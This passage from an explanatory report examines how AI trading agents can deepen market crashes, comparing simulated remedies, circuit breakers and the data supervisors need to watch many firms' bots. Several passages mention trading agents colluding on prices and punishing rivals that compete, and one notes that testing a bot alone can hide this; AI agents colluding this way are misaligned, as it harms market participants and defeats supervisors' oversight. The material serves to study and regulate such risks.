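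Kohli compared several remedies in the simulation of AI agents that manage savings, with agents holding 5% of the market. The table shows how each one changed the agent-driven fall that occurs in only 1% of five-day periods:

| Remedy | Change in the rare fall | Effect on trading or clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | about 0% | No clear effect |
| More personal advice | +6% | Clients gain about 0.4% a year |
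| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% | Clients lose about 2.3% a year |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% | Clients gain about 0.4% a year |
| Sales spread over ten days | −36% | No clear effect on clients |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% | No clear effect on clients |
| Cap on agents' daily trading | −35% | Cap applies on 15% of days |
| Five-day sales, varied settings and the cap | −63% | Cap applies on 0.7% of days |

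The cap in the table limits agents' trading to 10% of normal daily volume once it exceeds 20%. The first three remedies make agents' views more varied, but none reduced the rare fall, because the automatic risk rules drive the selling.

More varied views even made things slightly worse. When agents crowd into the same shares, their purchases partly offset the forced sales of those shares, and varied views remove this offset. Still, more personal advice reduced crowding in individual shares, and having more providers limits the damage from one faulty model.

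The best remedy also depends on which rule causes the selling. When every agent cut its holdings as volatility rose, varying the settings reduced the rare fall by 65%, while slower selling reduced it by 19%. When every agent cut its holdings after large losses, slower selling reduced it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

Part of the benefit of slower selling may come from how Kohli measures it. If agents take ten days to sell, a five-day window captures only half of the sales. The replay of the 2020 crash avoids this problem because it measures the whole fall. With agents holding 10% of the market, the combined remedy reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. The 2.5-point estimate comes from three runs, and its 95% interval extends from about zero to just over 5 points.

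Firms might not adopt slower selling voluntarily. In a crash, a platform that sells in one day finishes before platforms that take five, so each has a reason to be faster than the others even if all would do better by slowing down. Kohli's agents can't switch to a faster strategy in this way.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests safeguards on simulated trading agents that use language models to make decisions. When an outside shock hit the market, the agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 settings. Safeguards that included hard limits kept each fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without the agents. Splitting sales into smaller orders raised the number of agents needed to crash the market, but enough agents still crashed it.

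There is less evidence on remedies for collusion. In the double-auction experiment, oversight lowered sellers' prices only when their bosses weren't pressing for high margins.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when the price moves too far. In the American stock market, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggers a 15-minute halt, a 13% fall triggers another, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The pause gives people time to check the news and lets buyers arrive before the next trade.

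Kohli considers market-wide breakers necessary but says they act late. In the simulation, the rare agent-driven falls were well short of the 7% threshold. Breakers for single assets can act sooner. The E-Mini began to recover after its five-second pause in 2010, although one case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

A breaker may also speed up selling before it triggers, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today. Selling them gradually costs 0.5% of their value, while selling them at once costs 1.5%. If the market closes before the fund finishes, the delay costs it a further 4%. With a probability p of closure:

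gradual sale: 0.5% + p × 4%

immediate sale: 1.5%

The fund should sell at once when p is above 25%. As the price nears the threshold, p rises above 25% for more funds, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold. Bots that estimate p with the same model would all sell at the same moment.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory in 1994 that a circuit breaker can raise volatility near the threshold and make a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues (2024), also finds these effects.

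China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within about 13 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Investors were also worried about a falling currency, so the rule may not have caused all of the selling.

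American evidence is more reassuring but limited. The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index never fell 13% during trading on those days. An industry review in 2021 found no significant magnet effect, but on three of the days the halt came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for one to develop.

Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied trading pauses in individual Nasdaq shares. They found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause, and that volatility and spreads were higher after it, but that the pause helped the market find a new price. If that holds more widely, circuit breakers help by giving traders time to work out what an asset is worth, though the market may not be calm afterwards.

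### Why supervisors need data from many firms

Testing agents one at a time can miss dangers that come from the group. Suppose 50 firms each show their supervisor that their bot never sells more than 2% of a share's normal trading volume per minute. Every bot passes, but if all 50 sell in the same minute, they could sell up to 100% of the normal volume. Collusion is also hard to see when a bot is tested alone, because a bot that buys 3 units looks cautious until a rival buys more and the bot punishes it. Goldstein adds that a learning algorithm's behaviour depends on the other algorithms in its market, so a test without them may not show how it will behave.

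A supervisor can measure how closely agents act together without seeing each client's trades. Kohli scales every agent's net trading so that its typical size is 1, and adds up the results for each day. Then:

effective number of independent traders = (number of agents)² ÷ average of (daily total)²

When 100 agents trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and the daily total is typically about 10. The formula divides 10,000 by the square of that total, which gives 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 traders. If all 100 agents move together, the total is 100 in either direction and the formula gives one trader. A typical total of 50 gives four.

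Because the formula needs only totals, firms could use encryption to combine their figures and add random noise to hide individual clients. In Kohli's tests with 100,000 clients, the strictest privacy setting changed the estimate by only about 0.2%. But with the same setting, the noise triggered a cap on agents' trading on an extra 23% of days. With a million clients, this problem disappeared.

Kohli also built an index to predict rare falls:

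index = price impact × volatility × √(typical net agent trading ÷ daily volume) ÷ (1 − gain)

In simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56% of the differences in the size of later rare falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of model providers explained none. Leaving out the gain did not change the accuracy. But the forecasts were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median fall of 0.87. The index and the simulated markets also rest on similar assumptions about price impact, so the index may do worse with real data.

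Totals can reveal that agents are selling together, but not why. To distinguish the possible causes, a supervisor would need more detailed records:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agents agree? | Messages between agents and the instructions each one received |
| Did one agent copy another? | Precisely timed orders and the data each agent saw before acting |
| Did they share a model or signal? | The model version and data suppliers behind each order |
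| Would they punish a rival for competing? | A working copy of each program to test with the others |

EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm responsible for a trade. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms running the same model can report different codes for it. A common register of models and versions would fix this for regulated firms, but it would not cover anonymous crypto wallets.
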